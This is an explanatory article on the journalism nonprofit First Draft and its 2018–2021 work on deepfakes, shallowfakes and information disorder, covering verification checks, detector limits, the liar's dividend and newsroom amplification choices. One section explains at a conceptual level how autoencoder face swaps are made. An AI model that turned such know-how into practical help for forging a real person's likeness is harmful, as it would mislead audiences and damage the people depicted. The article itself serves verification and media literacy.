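# First Draft's work on deepfakes and manipulated media for journalists, 2018–2021

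## What First Draft was and how it classified manipulated media

First Draft was a nonprofit organisation that trained journalists to find, verify and report on material from social media, including the falsehoods that spread there. It began in June 2015 as a coalition of nine organisations and closed in June 2022. Its early work dealt mostly with eyewitness photographs and video. Between about 2018 and 2021 it also worked on manipulated media, meaning images and videos whose content or context someone has changed, by simple editing or with artificial intelligence (AI), in a way that may mislead and harm. It wrote definitions and newsroom guides, and worked with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies to study the effects of AI, on how social media platforms might label such material.

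### From a Google coalition to Brown University

The idea for First Draft came from Google. In an account of its first two years, First Draft credits Steve Grove and Olivia Ma of Google News Lab, the company's team for working with journalists, with bringing the founders together in New York in April 2015. (The same account dates the founding to July 2016, which must be a mistake, since Fortune (2015) reported the launch on 18 June 2015.) In November 2015, the journalism institute Poynter (2015) listed the members as Google News Lab itself, Bellingcat, Storyful, Eyewitness Media Hub, Reported.ly, Meedan, Emergent, Verification Junkie and Dig Deeper. *Google takes three big steps into eyewitness news*, a launch report on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, lists SAM Desk instead of Dig Deeper. The members shared a concern about news outlets publishing false material from social media. Alastair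 Reid, managing editor of the coalition's website, said this happened at major outlets every week, maybe every day.

Google News Lab paid for the website, according to *First Draft News launches website to help journalists find and use eyewitness media*, another Journalism.co.uk report. First Draft later announced that the Craig Newmark Philanthropic Fund and the News Integrity Initiative were paying for staff positions, and that the Knight Prototype Fund was supporting research with Lisa Fazio of Vanderbilt University. The Rita Allen Foundation's *First Draft News (a sponsored project of Meedan)* records a further grant. In 2016 the coalition grew into a wider Partner Network, which *First Draft Partner Network launches to connect media outlets and technology companies* describes as linking Facebook, Twitter and Google to twenty news organisations. First Draft had therefore taken money from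 Google and worked with all three companies before it advised platforms on labels, which is useful context for that advice but not evidence against it.

In October 2017 First Draft, which had four full-time employees, moved to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, a research centre for media and politics. It had just run CrossCheck, a project in which 37 newsroom partners in France and the UK checked online claims during the ten weeks before the French presidential election and produced 64 reports. The Harvard arrangement lasted little more than a year. Nieman Lab's *First Draft has left Harvard, citing problems with brand control* quoted this explanation: "In startup terms, it's an acquisition, ultimately." According to First Draft's *About* page, in 2019 it became an independent nonprofit under American tax law and opened a bureau in Sydney.

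First Draft closed on 14 June 2022. In *Update from First Draft Executive Director Claire Wardle*, Wardle (2022) announced that its mission would continue at the Information Futures Lab, a new centre at Brown University. She wrote that First Draft had trained more than 10,000 people, including journalists, health professionals and community leaders, and had employed almost 100 staff over its lifetime. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *School of Public Health launches new lab to combat misinformation, data deficits* (2022), First Draft's researchers and trainers also moved to the lab, whose directors were Wardle and the health journalist Stefanie Friedhoff.

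Co-founder Claire Wardle led First Draft during its work on manipulated media. She had earlier run social media for the UN Refugee Agency and research at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Victoria Kwan, the ethics and standards editor, trained as a lawyer and wrote the newsroom guide *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder* (2019). Wardle, Kwan, Tommy Shane, Emily Saltz and Claire Leibowicz wrote the labelling principles that First Draft published with the Partnership on AI.

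### How a face swap worked

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Redditor who posted pornographic videos with the performers' faces replaced by celebrities' faces. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, in *Deepfakes and cheap fakes*, date the first widely known amateur examples to November 2017. The usual method during First Draft's work on deepfakes was the face swap. *Snapshot Paper* (2019), an independent report published on the British government's website, describes the method in three stages, following the developer Alan Zucconi.

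Suppose a forger wants footage of person B to show person A instead. In the first stage, extraction, the forger collects video of both people, cuts it into frames and crops each frame to the face. The result is better if A and B have a similar face structure and head size.

The forger then trains an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short numerical code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. A face swap uses one encoder, E, and two decoders, D_A for person A and D_B for person B. Training adjusts all three until D_A(E(a)) closely resembles a, for pictures a of person A, and D_B(E(b)) closely resembles b, for pictures b of person B. Because E encodes both faces, its code tends to capture what varies in the same way for each of them, such as an open mouth or a raised eyebrow. Each decoder learns the features of its own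 person.

The swap itself is then one step. The forger feeds in a frame b of person B but rebuilds it with the other decoder, computing D_A(E(b)). Out comes A's face wearing B's expression. (The *Snapshot Paper* has the two people the wrong way round in its sentence on this step, although it describes the result correctly.)

The last stage, creation, puts the new face back into the video, matching the angle of B's head in every frame. Zucconi considered this the hardest part. It relied on hand-written code, unlike the earlier stages, which used machine learning, and it was more prone to errors. A face swap also produced no sound, so the forger needed a voice impersonator, and BuzzFeed's fake of Barack Obama showed how hard it was to match a voice to the footage. Packages such as FakeApp made the process easier, but the results tended to be poor.

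Face re-enactment, a technique related to face swapping, changes the expressions of a person in existing footage without replacing the face. The software needed only one video of that person, who had to sit fairly still and look at the camera. Other related software generated faces of people who do not exist, or built a model of someone's voice that could read out any text.

Slowing a clip down is much simpler. The editor opens one recording, changes the playback speed and saves it, without filming a second person or training a network. The voice is the speaker's own. Speeding a clip up is as easy. Someone did it to footage of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta at a White House press conference, so that he seemed aggressive towards a member of staff. Cutting takes a little more work. An edited clip from a Democratic primary debate added long pauses and the sound of crickets, so that Michael Bloomberg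 seemed to have left his opponents speechless.

The gap in effort has since narrowed. In 2019 the *Snapshot Paper* stated that high-quality deepfakes still required specialist skills and software that was not widely available. By June 2026 the communication researcher Yotam Ophir was describing a change in the "speed, scale, and accessibility of content creation" in an interview with Santos (*Why misinformation persists*, 2026).

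### Names for altered footage

Synthetic media, the broadest of the technical terms, covers images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. It includes the voice copies that the software company Lyrebird made for people with motor neurone disease to use once they could no longer speak. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for synthetic video, images or audio that make a person appear to say or do something they did not. Usage varies, and the *Snapshot Paper* also counts a generated face that belongs to no real person as a deepfake.

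A shallowfake is a recording altered with simple tools, for example by slowing or cutting it. Kwan gives First Draft's definition as "a low-quality video manipulation". "Low-quality" can mislead, since the technique is crude but a slowed clip may look as sharp as the original. Nieman Lab (2020) quotes a fuller description by Wardle, who wrote of accessible tools that "slow down, speed up, omit or otherwise manipulate context". Others say "cheapfake", from a term that the Social Science Research Council's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* credits to Paris and Donovan. "Shallowfake" has remained in use, at least among police. INTERPOL's *False Facades* has separate categories for shallowfakes and "hybrid shallowfakes".

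Manipulated media includes both deepfakes and shallowfakes. *It matters how platforms label manipulated media*, an article by Saltz, Shane and colleagues with the Partnership on AI, defines it as any image or video whose content or context someone has edited, at any level of sophistication, with the potential to mislead and cause harm. Because the definition covers context, it includes an old, unretouched photograph that someone has posted as if it were new.

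### Why First Draft dropped "fake news"

First Draft developed its wider vocabulary because it was dissatisfied with the phrase "fake news". *Understanding Information Disorder*, which Wardle wrote in 2019 and updated online in 2020, gives two reasons to avoid the phrase. The first is that it describes the problem badly, since much of the material is genuine but out of context, and most of it is not news but rumours, memes, manipulated videos and targeted advertisements. The second, which Wardle thought more powerful, is that politicians around the world had used the phrase to attack professional journalism. Audiences had begun to associate it with outlets such as CNN and the BBC, and reporters who used it lent it legitimacy.

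For video there is a more specific difficulty. Kwan suggested that newsrooms call a doctored clip "altered", "manipulated" or "distorted", because "fake" may confuse readers when the clip started as a genuine recording. (The advice sits a little awkwardly beside the word "shallowfake".)

In place of "fake news" First Draft used "information disorder", an umbrella term for three things. Wardle (2018), in *Information Disorder*, a glossary, defined them by falseness and by intent to harm:

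- Misinformation is false, but the person sharing it does not mean to cause harm.
- Disinformation is false, and someone has created or spread it deliberately to cause harm.
- Malinformation is genuine, and someone shares it to cause harm. Publishing a person's private address is one example.

A clip of a politician's speech, slowed down to damage her, is disinformation when its maker posts it but misinformation when a viewer who believes it forwards it. An editor looking at the second post may be unable to tell which it is. The Social Science Research Council's *Defining "disinformation" and related concepts* raises this objection more generally, suggesting that it may be best to speak of misinformation and disinformation together because intent is so hard to establish.

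Malinformation has had the least stable definition of the three terms. The glossary limited it to genuine information, but by 2020 the guide also included genuine content that someone had "warped and reframed", which is hard to distinguish from disinformation. An explainer from the Australian university QUT (2025) broadens the term in a similar way and notes that it is less common than the other two.

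### The seven types

Wardle also classified the content itself. *Fake news. It's complicated*, the original First Draft article from February 2017, arranged seven types on a scale that "loosely measures the intent to deceive". The table takes its order, from satire to fabrication, and its examples from the later guide.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | Humour that some people take for fact | A French satirical site's joke that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands |
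| False connection | A headline that promises more than the story delivers | Clickbait from news outlets |
| Misleading content | A selective quotation, statistic or crop that changes the meaning | A *New York Times* chart of judicial appointments with its drawings out of scale |
| False context | Genuine material with a false account of what it shows | A 2015 photograph of Syrian refugees in Greece, posted as a migrant "caravan" bound for the United States |
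| Imposter content | A false message under a real organisation's or person's name | A notice with the BBC's logo telling Britons to vote on different days according to party |
| Manipulated content | Genuine material that someone has altered | A photograph of an Arizona voting queue with an immigration arrest pasted in |
| Fabricated content | Material that is wholly false | A story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump |

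Some readers objected to the inclusion of satire. Wardle answered that people used the label strategically to get rumours past fact-checkers, and that readers lose sight of where a joke came from as strangers repost it. Another weakness is that the types describe what someone did to the material but not why, so the scale places a clip that a supporter doctored for laughs near the deceptive end. For a newsroom, though, the types are more practical than the three categories of information disorder, because an editor who finds the original recording can see that a clip is altered without knowing anything about the person who posted it.

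The guide classifies altered footage as manipulated content, which it covers in chapter 6. In one example, someone altered a *Teen Vogue* video of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to tear up the US Constitution instead of a paper gun target. Thousands of people shared the altered version. The chapter also includes the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

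Chapter 7 of the guide describes deepfakes as the "next wave" of fabricated content. Its example is a clip of Mark Zuckerberg that the clip's makers posted to see whether Instagram would take it down. Instagram said the clip broke no rules. CBS objected because the clip carried the network's logo, which would also make it imposter content.

The two chapters overlap. A face swap starts from a genuine recording, so it fits the definition of manipulated content at least as well as that of wholly false content. The guide's caption describes the González video as "fabricated", although it appears in the chapter on manipulation. The definition that First Draft later shared with the Partnership on AI avoids this problem by counting deepfakes, simple edits and genuine pictures used in a false context all as manipulated media. But this gives "manipulated" two meanings in First Draft's work, since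 it is one of seven types in the 2019 guide and covers nearly the whole field in the writing on labels.

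## Judging the threat from deepfakes, simple edits and false denials

First Draft saw deepfakes as a secondary threat. In 2018 Claire Wardle argued that misleading use of genuine material was a larger problem. By 2020 she was more worried about people denying real events than about AI fakes. She did expect deepfake technology to become dangerous by about 2022.

### Wardle's view from 2018 to 2020

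Experts already disagreed about deepfakes in June 2018, when First Draft and WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists to discuss them. According to WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), some technical researchers thought detection would keep up and much of the talk was hype, while people who worked on platforms or with vulnerable communities were more afraid because faked content was already causing riots. The report also records a remark similar to one Wardle made two years later: "We should be more worried about the inability to show anything is real."

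In December 2018, Wardle's main concern was ordinary misleading posts. First Draft had spent six months monitoring the Brazilian presidential election and the US midterms. In Nieman Lab's *Forget deepfakes*, she wrote that most of what it saw in both countries had a "kernel of truth": recycled pictures, images out of context, and statistics that readers could easily misread. She wrote of deepfakes, "Maybe I'm being naive, but this isn't what I'm worried about at all."

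She wrote that academics and technologists agreed deepfakes were about four years away from being sophisticated enough to do real harm, and that others were racing to build detection tools. Divisive memes, meanwhile, were already circulating in closed groups of friends and family, where she believed people were more susceptible. Fact-checkers could not formally check much of this material, and because it was legal, there was little platforms could or should do about it.

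This was a judgement about what was common, not what had the most effect. Wardle gave no figures for either election. She admitted that the memes might have no disproportionate impact, but thought there was no time to wait ten years for long-term studies.

Rubina Madan Fillion of The Intercept wrote a more alarmed piece for the same series, Nieman Lab's *Fighting the reality of deepfakes*. She feared that political leaders would dismiss critical coverage as fabrication and that forgers would adapt to each new method of detection. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu had noticed that people in deepfakes blinked too rarely. A few weeks after his team published this, they began receiving links to fakes in which people blinked naturally. But most of Fillion's examples of fakes that had misled people were not deepfakes. In one, someone had spliced news coverage with a visual effects clip to make a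 passenger plane seem to flip over before landing. The video had 14 million views before Facebook limited its spread.

In August 2019 Wardle took her argument to a wider audience in a video for The New York Times, part of which was a deepfake. According to Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (2019), she argued in it that the probable impact of deepfakes was overhyped. She ended by asking viewers not to share anything unless they were completely certain it was true, "because it's not worth the risk".

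She thought the technology could do harm. Scholastic's *When You Can't Trust Your Eyes* quotes her calling deepfakes "eerily dystopian" and predicting that they would become more realistic and cheaper to make. But she also thought people could be deceived without them. Most of the content she described in Scientific American's *Misinformation Has Created a New World Disorder* was meant to confuse people and undermine their trust in institutions, not to persuade them of anything in particular. An old photograph with a false caption can do that as well as a deepfake can.

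By 2020 her emphasis had shifted to false denials. In *How to fight deepfake and cheapfake videos* (2020), the transcript of a panel she chaired at ISOJ, an online journalism conference, she said she was not "losing sleep over the threat of deepfakes right now" and was more worried about people denying real events by calling them deepfakes. But she warned that as the technology improved, "we could actually be in really serious trouble by 2022", which matches the four-year estimate in her 2018 article.

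The other panellists' experience supported Wardle's view of the current threat. Rhona Tarrant of Storyful, which verifies social media footage for newsrooms, said that most of the deepfakes she saw came from people warning about deepfakes. Her biggest problem was video taken out of context. Christina Anagnostopoulos of Reuters said that her colleagues had not come across any deepfakes "that we know of". A deepfake good enough to fool Reuters would not have been counted. Wardle said that the data on this kind of content were very poor.

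Wardle did not want journalists to be flippant about deepfakes, because they were already a huge problem for women. Anagnostopoulos cited 2019 research that found 96% of deepfakes were pornographic. Audio also worried Wardle. An audio impersonation of Jair Bolsonaro had caused problems in Brazil's 2018 election, and reporters had no equivalent of a reverse image search for checking voice messages they received on WhatsApp.

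Others cited by WCLK (2020) also thought that people had exaggerated the danger. Keir Giles told a 2020 discussion hosted by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence that deepfakes "no longer have the power to shock", because the public had heard so much about them. Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, thought instead that propagandists got better results from simpler fakes, such as a photograph with a false caption. If Giles was right, publicity about deepfakes protects people, but it also makes genuine recordings easier to dismiss.

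### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this second effect the "liar's dividend", a concept that MediaWell's *How Misinformation Spreads* dates to 2018. Suppose a genuine recording shows a politician taking a bribe. Once the public knows that software can produce such a recording, she can say that someone faked it. She does not have to prove this, or even convince most people. She needs only enough doubt to keep some of her support, and the doubt may last until experts have examined the footage. The denial does not require anyone to make a deepfake, but it becomes more believable as real deepfakes improve and more people hear about them.

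First Draft may never have adopted the phrase, but it helped describe the danger early. The 2018 report with WITNESS calls it "plausible deniability" and warns that perpetrators could reflexively answer incriminating footage with "That's a deepfake". According to the report, courts in rich countries and long investigations would probably cope, but fast-moving news was a greater concern.

One early case, in Gabon, does not quite fit the definition. People suspected that a video of the president was a deepfake, and a failed coup followed. According to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*, forensic analysis never found any manipulation. The doubters may well have been sincere, in which case no liar gained from the loss of trust. The same article cites a report by Deeptrace Labs, a detection company, which found no known use of deepfakes in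 disinformation campaigns at the time.

Deepfakes may also tend to create uncertainty more than they mislead, according to MediaWell's summary of an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes the experiment, which used three different cuts of BuzzFeed's fake of Barack Obama.

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise five studies they ran between 2020 and 2022, with more than 15,000 American adults, to test whether politicians benefit from false denials. Participants learned of a real scandal, such as a politician's offensive remarks about race or gender, from either a video or a text. Some then read a response in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake and added that nobody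 could know what was true with so much misinformation around. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

When the scandal was reported in text, falsely calling the story misinformation increased support for the politician. In one of the studies, 44% of people who read only about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also saw the claim of misinformation. The claim increased support more than an apology or silence did, even among supporters of the opposing party. It did not reduce trust in the media.

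For video, the researchers found no dividend in most cases, and people still believed what they saw. This result fits poorly with a theory that began with worries about deepfakes, and it suggests that the danger Wardle described in 2020 had not yet fully arrived. But in the most recent of the five studies, the researchers found some sign that false claims about video might work better as awareness of deepfakes grew, and none of the data is later than 2022. Schiff and colleagues also found some evidence that fact-checking can remove the dividend, which is a reason for newsrooms to check a politician's denial as carefully as the original story.

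### What warnings do to genuine videos

Campaigns to raise awareness of deepfakes could do harm if that awareness makes denial easier. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022).

In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. In each group, about half also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The second experiment used a 2002 clip of a real politician, Mitt Romney, promising to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for a Republican. The analysis covered 1,925 people who knew his party, about half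 of whom saw the warning.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The table shows the effect of the warning on the average rating.

| Video | Viewers | Increase in belief that it was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | 700 | 0.5 points |
| Real video of the actor | 696 | 0.73 points |
| Real video of Romney | 1,925 | 0.26 points |

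The warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real videos from fake ones. The share who thought the clip of Romney was a deepfake rose from 24.2% to 34.6%, and the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points.

The experiments probably do not show how large the effect is in ordinary life. The warning appeared directly above the clip, whereas most people hear about deepfakes in the news and see a politician's video at another time. The samples were not representative, and the effect may fade. It may also be stronger among people who often read such warnings. But Ternovski and colleagues point to real cases of the same mistake. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage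 cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye".

At ISOJ, Wardle said that journalists seemed to have to talk about deepfakes to educate people, but that talking about them a lot led people to think that a genuine clip "was probably a deepfake". Tarrant's answer was to avoid alarmist headlines and to encourage scepticism without cynicism. WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* describes how talk of deepfakes had compromised truthful videos from countries such as Myanmar.

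First Draft's New York Times video is harder to judge. In it, First Draft told viewers that the danger was overhyped, nearly the opposite of the warning in the experiments. But it also showed them a deepfake and asked them not to share anything they were unsure of, which could easily have left a viewer more doubtful of everything. The experiments did not test a mixed message like this.

The course that First Draft started in 2020 looks safer. It sent members of the public a daily text message for 14 days to teach them the tactics that manipulators use, and Wardle said a randomised trial was about to begin. Ternovski and colleagues cite research in which similar training somewhat improved how well people told deepfakes from real videos, although the benefit varied with their digital literacy, political knowledge and partisanship. The evidence therefore counts against general warnings about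 deepfakes, but not against teaching people to recognise a particular trick or make a particular check, such as looking for the source of a clip.

### The cost to newsrooms

John Bowers, Tim Hwang and Jonathan Zittrain agreed with Wardle that the danger was overstated, but they argued in a November 2019 article for Nieman Lab that deepfakes would hurt newsrooms even if they persuaded few people. They didn't expect deepfakes to be much more persuasive than existing fakes, because propagandists are pragmatic and can often mislead people with text or a crudely edited photo. People who believe a conspiracy theory also tend to want it to be true, so better fake evidence may not convince many more people.

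The harm to newsrooms comes from delay. A careful newsroom does not report on a clip until it has confirmed whether the clip is real. A sophisticated fake makes this slower and more expensive, and because calling something a deepfake can be a highly political act, the newsroom has to get it right. In the first hours, then, the outlets that comment on the clip are the less careful ones, and they may set the story. (Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain call complete certainty "Wardle's standard", although in the video she was asking it of the public.)

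The liar's dividend can also harm newsrooms that publish genuine footage. In their example, a news outlet publishes a video leaked by a White House staffer, and the White House calls it an excellent deepfake. The forensic argument that follows is unlikely to end in agreement. The outlet loses credibility, and the next whistleblower may decide not to come forward.

They suggested that newsrooms work more closely with detection researchers, perhaps through a hotline for suspicious clips, and that platforms share data on where a clip first appeared and whether anyone had coordinated its spread. More contentiously, they proposed that newsrooms report on an investigation while it was still going on, much as they liveblog a political event. At ISOJ, Tarrant criticised outlets that post unconfirmed footage and tell the audience "you decide". Reporting real checks as they happen is better than that,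 but it still publicises a clip before anyone knows whether it is genuine.

Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain's optimism about persuasion rested partly on better detection and greater public awareness, and both now look like weaker defences. Matthew Wright, a cybersecurity researcher on the ISOJ panel, said that no team in a Facebook detection contest had exceeded 70% accuracy on videos that were new to its software. In experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, awareness of deepfakes made people more suspicious of videos but no better at identifying fakes. Deepfakes may therefore persuade more people than Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain expected, but poor detection also strengthens their argument about cost.

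### The 2022 forecast and later evidence

Wardle's prediction of "really serious trouble by 2022" seems to have been too early, at least for politics. In March 2022, a prominent deepfake did show Ukraine's president ordering his country's military to surrender, as CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* recounts. But CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, still wrote in 2024 that the most convincing deepfakes took a lot of data and time, and that most people who wanted to do harm would probably choose something easier.

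The situation had worsened by 2025. Kennedy's *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video?* cites New York Times reporting that AI fakes had deepened social and partisan divisions and strengthened antigovernment feeling, especially on the far right. The newspaper also reported that Romania had to hold its 2024 presidential election again because a court judged that AI fakery involving one candidate may have swung it. That judgement is not a measurement of the fakery's effect, and a set of striking cases cannot show how common deepfakes are compared with miscaptioned photographs. Still, Wardle and Hwang both wrote when a convincing deepfake was much harder to make than a false caption, and that difference has shrunk.

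Wardle's worry about real events has held up better than the date she gave. Saslow and Schaff's *Deepfake Expert Hany Farid Struggles to Verify Reality* profiles a leading specialist who had to work out whether a viral video of an American-made missile hitting an Iranian elementary school was a hoax or evidence of a war crime. Such checks could be slow even in 2018, when the report with WITNESS cited an image from Ghouta, Syria, that took three days to verify. If the missile video was genuine, those responsible could deny it while Farid checked it.

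## Verifying and reporting a manipulated video

In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk or ill, drew millions of views on social media. First Draft made it a standard example in its advice to newsrooms, and it is a good test of that advice because the trick was so simple. An editor had to find out whether the video was genuine, decide whether to report on it and, if so, avoid spreading the lie to people who had missed it.

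### Checking the recording

In *Verifying Online Information*, Urbani (2019) tells journalists to ask first whether the event happened. The story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump fails this test, but the Pelosi video passes because she did give the speech. Urbani then sets out five detailed checks, each with five possible grades. The table gives the lowest and highest grades for video.

| Check | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
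|---|---|---|
| Provenance: is this the original? | A search finds earlier versions | The source sent it directly and has spoken to the newsroom |
| Source: who filmed it? | It came from an anonymous email or chat number | The source's answers match the weather, the device and their online history |
| Date: when did they film it? | It arrived anonymously, without metadata | Weather and shadows match the time and place the source gave |
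| Location: where did they film it? | The video has too few visual clues | The source's answers match visible features of the area |
| Motivation: why did they film it? | Nobody knows who filmed it | The source has explained the circumstances |

Provenance comes first because a mistake there can invalidate the other answers. It is nearly the only check that exposes the Pelosi video. The clip would do quite well on date and location, since she did speak at that time and place, but its provenance grade drops to the lowest level as soon as someone finds the original, which proves the alteration. The grades suit eyewitness footage, where a low grade is a reason not to use the clip, whereas the low grade of a doctored video is what journalists need to report.

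A journalist can look for an earlier version of a clip by taking a still from it and running a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online. The browser plugin InVID splits a video into stills and searches for each one. Slowing a video doesn't change its pictures, so a still from the slowed Pelosi clip should match the original. At ISOJ, Rhona Tarrant of Storyful also suggested typing a description of the scene into a search engine in several languages.

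The next step is to compare the two versions. Tarrant described how Storyful did this with the clip of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta. Her team found the original on the broadcaster C-SPAN, lined the two versions up frame by frame and found extra frames in the one from the White House. For a piece of altered audio, they lined up the sound waves in an editing program. A comparison like this would show the same words taking longer in the altered Pelosi video than in the original.

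First Draft's online version of *Verifying Online Information* describes the limits of the other checks. The person who posts a video may not have filmed it, and in the Pelosi case the concern was who had edited it. A post's timestamp shows when the video was uploaded, not when it was filmed. Most platforms remove a file's metadata, so the journalist has to ask the uploader for the original. Motive is nearly impossible to verify, because even someone asked directly may not tell the truth.

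Sometimes there is no original to find. Tarrant said that Storyful could not always confirm or debunk a clip, and that night footage was especially hard. Audio was even harder to verify. Christina Anagnostopoulos recalled that Reuters had contacted people who knew a footballer who had died in a plane accident to check a voice message supposedly from him. Her team debunked a fake Trump interview by tracking down the impersonator.

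### Visual tells and detectors

None of these checks depends on spotting signs of AI. In *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS lists some visual tells, such as overly smooth skin, teeth without detail and distortion around the hairline, but he calls looking for them the least robust approach because forgers adapt, as they did after blinking became a known tell. People are also not very good at spotting fakes. Matthew Wright told the ISOJ panel that visitors to an MIT Media Lab test site got about 73% of their answers right, and that the site did not use the latest fakes.

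Automatic detectors had problems beyond the poor contest results that Wright reported. His team's tool worked well on a single face looking at the camera but struggled with other poses or several faces. It also reported high confidence whatever the conditions, and often higher confidence when the video was strange. He wanted a tool that could give no verdict when it was unsure. Gregory adds that forensic tools become less useful as people compress and reshare a video, and that finding no evidence of tampering does not prove a recording genuine.

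The Pelosi video shows a more basic limit of checking for signs of AI generation. Every frame was genuine, so there were no badly generated teeth for a viewer to notice or synthetic face for a deepfake detector to find.

Detectors were still unreliable in 2025. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a review of research by Columbia's Tow Center, found that tools often failed on fakes made with techniques missing from their training data. The results were also hard to interpret, because a reporter cannot tell from a score of "70 percent human" what someone changed or whether the change affects the meaning. In a University of Mississippi experiment, journalists sometimes relied too heavily on a detector, especially when its result matched their first instinct. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested widely used commercial tools on political deepfakes and found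 that some performed notably worse than others.

Better detectors won't necessarily solve this. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), people trust a detector more as it improves, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous. Human judgement is no substitute either. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), combining visual and audio cues helped people judge real videos but helped little with deepfakes.

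Invisible watermarks, which some AI generators now put in their output, are more promising. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how detection tools used one in July 2026 to identify a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support, which had already gone viral. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that Google has also given some fact-checkers access to its detection tools, and that OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026. Claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of the fact checks that the British organisation Full Fact published in the study period. But a watermark helps only if the generator adds one, and simple edits like the Pelosi video have none.

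Current advice remains close to what First Draft taught in 2019. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) treats tools as parts of a longer process rather than as a way to settle whether an item is real or fake. It distinguishes authentication (establishing where an item came from) from verification (checking whether it shows what people claim), and First Draft's five checks cover both.

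### Deciding whether to cover it

During the 2017 French election, First Draft began to doubt that editors should always publicly debunk a video they know is false. Its CrossCheck project had to choose which rumours to debunk in public, and staff worried that a debunk could spread a rumour from a small community to a large audience. First Draft's *10 questions to ask before covering misinformation* cites a BuzzFeed journalist's report that users of the message board 4chan were celebrating news stories about leaked material on Emmanuel Macron. After the election, First Draft mostly stopped publishing its findings and emailed them to newsrooms instead.

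Amplification is First Draft's word for spreading a falsehood further by reporting on it, even to debunk it. Its answer was the tipping point, the moment when a falsehood has spread so far that reporting on it does more good than harm. An editor who reports too early gives the hoaxer a larger audience. One who waits too long may find that the falsehood is out of control. First Draft's *How to avoid amplifying misinformation* (2021), a training handout, arranges the signals to spell POINT:

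- Platforms: has it jumped from one to another?
- Outlets: have other journalists covered it?
- Influencers: has one of them shared it?
- Numbers: how many people are engaging with it?
- Travel: has it left the community where it began?

The list has no thresholds. Kwan wrote that a false accusation with 5,000 shares is more newsworthy than one with five, but she did not say how many shares make one newsworthy. She also warned that people can manipulate a platform's list of trending topics.

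Kwan's *Responsible reporting on disinformation* describes how First Draft applied the idea during the 2019 British election. On 2 November, staff noticed a tweet with images of an invented *Daily Mirror* article claiming that Jo Swinson, the Liberal Democrat leader, had shot squirrels with a slingshot. The tweet had almost 1,000 shares, many from anonymous Labour supporters, but First Draft said nothing about it. A second invented article appeared on the blogging site Medium on 5 November, and pro-Brexit Facebook groups later shared it nearly 4,000 times. First Draft still waited, because the groups were mostly partisan. It decided to report on the claim only after the radio station LBC asked Swinson about it on 19 November.

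The delay was defensible, but it shows a weakness in the rule. First Draft reported the hoax because another outlet had already raised it. If LBC had followed the same rule, it might not have reported the hoax either, leaving the Facebook users who saw it without a correction. First Draft also could not know how many of them believed it.

The Pelosi video was an easier case. It had millions of views, and the US president and officials in his administration had drawn attention to it, so not reporting on it would have protected few people. The Center for Journalism Ethics at the University of Wisconsin still recommended the tipping point in a 2024 guide, advising reporters to wait until a large audience is clearly about to absorb the message.

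A case from 2024 shows how hard it is to hold back. A recording seemed to capture the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks. According to CJR, several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified, but many journalists went to interview parents anyway. The principal received death threats. Police, with help from two forensics experts and FBI consultants, established that an employee had made the recording with AI voice cloning. Reporting that the clip was unverified did little to protect the principal, which counts against the proposal by Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain that newsrooms report on their checks while still carrying them out.

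Newsrooms can avoid part of the dilemma by explaining a trick before anyone uses it, which researchers call prebunking. At ISOJ, Claire Wardle described a newsroom that had learned that some voting machines seemed to switch a voter's choice because the glue behind the screens had dried out. The journalists planned to hold the explanation until election night in case a video appeared, but she told them to publish it straight away.

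### The Standards Sessions

First Draft developed its advice on the Pelosi video with working journalists. Within weeks of the clip's appearance, it held off-the-record meetings in London, New York and Sydney, which it summarised in *Standards Sessions #1*. Some participants said the president's involvement had made the video impossible to ignore, but they also discussed whether their own organisations' coverage had made more people aware of it. Many outlets had reported on Facebook's decision to leave the video up, and this coverage may have publicised the clip without giving readers enough evidence that it was false.

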